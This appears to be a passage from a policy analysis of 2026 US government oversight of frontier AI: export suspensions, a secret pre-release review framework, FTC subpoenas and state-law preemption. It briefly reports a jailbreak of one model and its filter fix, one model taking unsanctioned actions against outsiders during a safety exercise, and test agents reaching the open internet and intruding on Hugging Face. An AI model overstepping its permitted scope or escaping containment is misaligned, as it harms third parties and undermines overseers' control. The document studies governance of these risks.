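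David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the result as a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method was narrow, the weaknesses were minor and already known, and it had received only verbal evidence. The company later found that eight other models, including a Chinese one, could produce the same demonstration.

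Anthropic's test suggests the jailbreak was a poor reason for an emergency withdrawal, since a foreign intelligence service could have got the same help elsewhere. The government might reasonably have feared that one successful method would lead to worse ones, but it has not published an assessment that would let outsiders judge. The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards also does not explain why Mythos 5 had to be withdrawn, because that model had fewer safeguards to bypass. The fear that someone would divert Mythos 5 to a foreign government is a better explanation.

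All these reasons concern people misusing the models. There is no public record of officials considering whether the models themselves might work around restrictions, deceive their overseers or resist being stopped.

### What changed before the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he said Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He kept the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models.

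Anthropic describes its side of the settlement in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It trained a new filter that blocks the method Amazon had found more than 99 per cent of the time and passes the blocked requests to an older model. The filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power and staff for joint research.

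It is unclear which of these changes persuaded Lutnick. In *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Fox Business could not identify the specific changes or assurances behind the decision. The filter dealt with the jailbreak, but Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale worldwide without announcing any new check on whether customers worked for a foreign military. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the company's promises may have mattered more than the filter.

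The settlement did not address the models' own conduct, which became a problem within weeks. On 25 July, Mythos 5 began taking unsanctioned actions against outsiders during the UK AI Security Institute's exercise. A filter trained to recognise one way of asking for help with hacking gives little protection against an agent that starts an attack without being asked.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

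OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The company had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the number to about 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

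Nobody has published a legal order requiring any of this. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no order was needed, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The timing only partly supports that argument, because Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had started working with officials on the release before Anthropic's models went offline.

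The better evidence comes from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau. In July, a member of Congress asked him whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route (S&P Global, 2026). Because he can restrict their products, his answer gives companies good reason to volunteer.

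### A framework the public cannot read

The administration finished the framework at the end of July and chose not to publish it. Outsiders know about it mainly from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. The framework leaves out openly released models. Various officials, rather than a single office, conduct the review, so a company may not know whose objection it has to answer.

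The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework's text in August and then sued for it, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. It also asked for records showing the framework's legal authority. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). They include a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government claimed exemptions for classified information, information protected by other statutes, and internal deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

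Some secrecy makes sense, because developers could train models to pass published test questions and criminals could use a detailed account of what a model can attack. These reasons do not obviously justify withholding the definition of a covered model, the length of the review or the legal authority for it. The EU publishes its threshold, its deadlines and its procedure for demanding access to a model while keeping companies' test results confidential.

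In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could prevent foreign testers such as the UK AI Security Institute from accessing new models.

### Speed and discretion

An order that takes effect within hours is valuable when a model is causing harm that grows quickly, and the June letter shows that a company will obey one. But officials issued it with few checks. Kessler told Congress that no other department had to sign off on the letter, which closed down a product, whereas the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications.

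Without a published standard, it is also hard to tell a security decision from a political one. The Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June letter. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But it soon limited GPT-5.6 too and settled with Anthropic in 18 days, which would be unlikely if it were trying to ruin the company. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress's article, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He objects that the same secret process would let a president favour one company or give a political party early access to a powerful model.

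Members of both parties asked Lutnick for the legal basis and standards behind the letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published on 18 June. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Congress could still let officials act immediately but require them to give written reasons within days and defend those reasons in court.

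### Little reach inside the company

An export control applies when technology crosses a border or reaches a foreigner. Within Anthropic, the June letter restricted access only by nationality. It barred foreign employees from using Mythos 5, including any who knew how to fix its safeguards. An American employee could have kept running the model on the company's servers with any tools and permissions.

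The voluntary framework depends on a planned release, so if a company never means to release a model, there is no date from which to count back 30 days. The one exception Axios reports is that during the review the company must store the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and keep detailed logs of who uses it. Those logs would help to catch a thief, but they would not necessarily record what an agent did after an authorised employee started it.

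OpenAI's tests show how much this leaves out. The government cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release on 8 July, the same day agents in those tests reached the open internet. Nothing public indicates that the government's reviewers knew about the company's earlier warnings. Most of the agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI says it never meant to release.

In another presidential document, a memorandum of 5 June, Trump told national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "steerable, and controllable", as the Congressional Research Service notes. This requirement protects the government as a customer but imposes no general duty on developers.

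### Subpoenas from the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can ask about internal incidents more directly. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began over the summer. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

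The FTC is using its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Suppose a company tells customers it always tests its agents in sealed environments, while its engineers' messages discuss a known gap. The FTC could demand those messages, question the executives who approved the statement and bring a case for deception. It could do so whether the agents had run on a public or an internal model, as long as the records were relevant to what the company told its customers.

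A subpoena therefore compels evidence about past conduct, including sworn answers, which neither the framework nor the export letter does. But the process is slow, and the FTC usually keeps the material confidential unless it brings a case. A company that has made no misleading promise is harder to pursue. Hugging Face's losses also do not fit easily under a consumer protection law, since it was not harmed as a customer of OpenAI.

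The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of this broad prohibition. But it can obtain an order that changes how the company works, often for 20 years and with regular outside assessments, and seek penalties if the company violates the order. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and lead it to change the design of its models.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

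The administration was also trying to remove the state laws that do apply to frontier developers. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against what he considers burdensome state regulation of AI. The order requires the attorney general to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court and ties some federal funding to states' AI rules, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025). The law firm DWT (2025) expected states to contest any concrete step taken under it.

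A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. A court would have to strike the law down, or Congress would have to override it. The order therefore also calls for federal legislation, with limits on which state laws it should override (Morrison Foerster). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models (Reason, 2026).

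Congress has not passed a dedicated AI law. The Congressional Research Service describes a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would outline transparency rules and security tests for frontier models. Meanwhile, states have continued to legislate. Illinois adopted its frontier law about seven months after the December order, and California's lawmakers are trying to strengthen theirs.

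Of the two requests from March, a bar on state regulation of AI development would matter much more for AI systems that resist control, because SB 53 governs how developers assess and report risks, including risks from internal use. Protection from liability for other people's misuse would not obviously help OpenAI in a case like the July intrusion, because no customer told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

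Companies reasonably complain about having to meet different deadlines in California, New York and Illinois. One federal law could give them a single set of duties, backed by better technical staff. But if Congress overrode the state laws before writing a replacement, developers would no longer have to publish their safety frameworks or report critical safety incidents to a state. The federal government would still have a voluntary review under unpublished terms and an export power that it has so far used against misuse.
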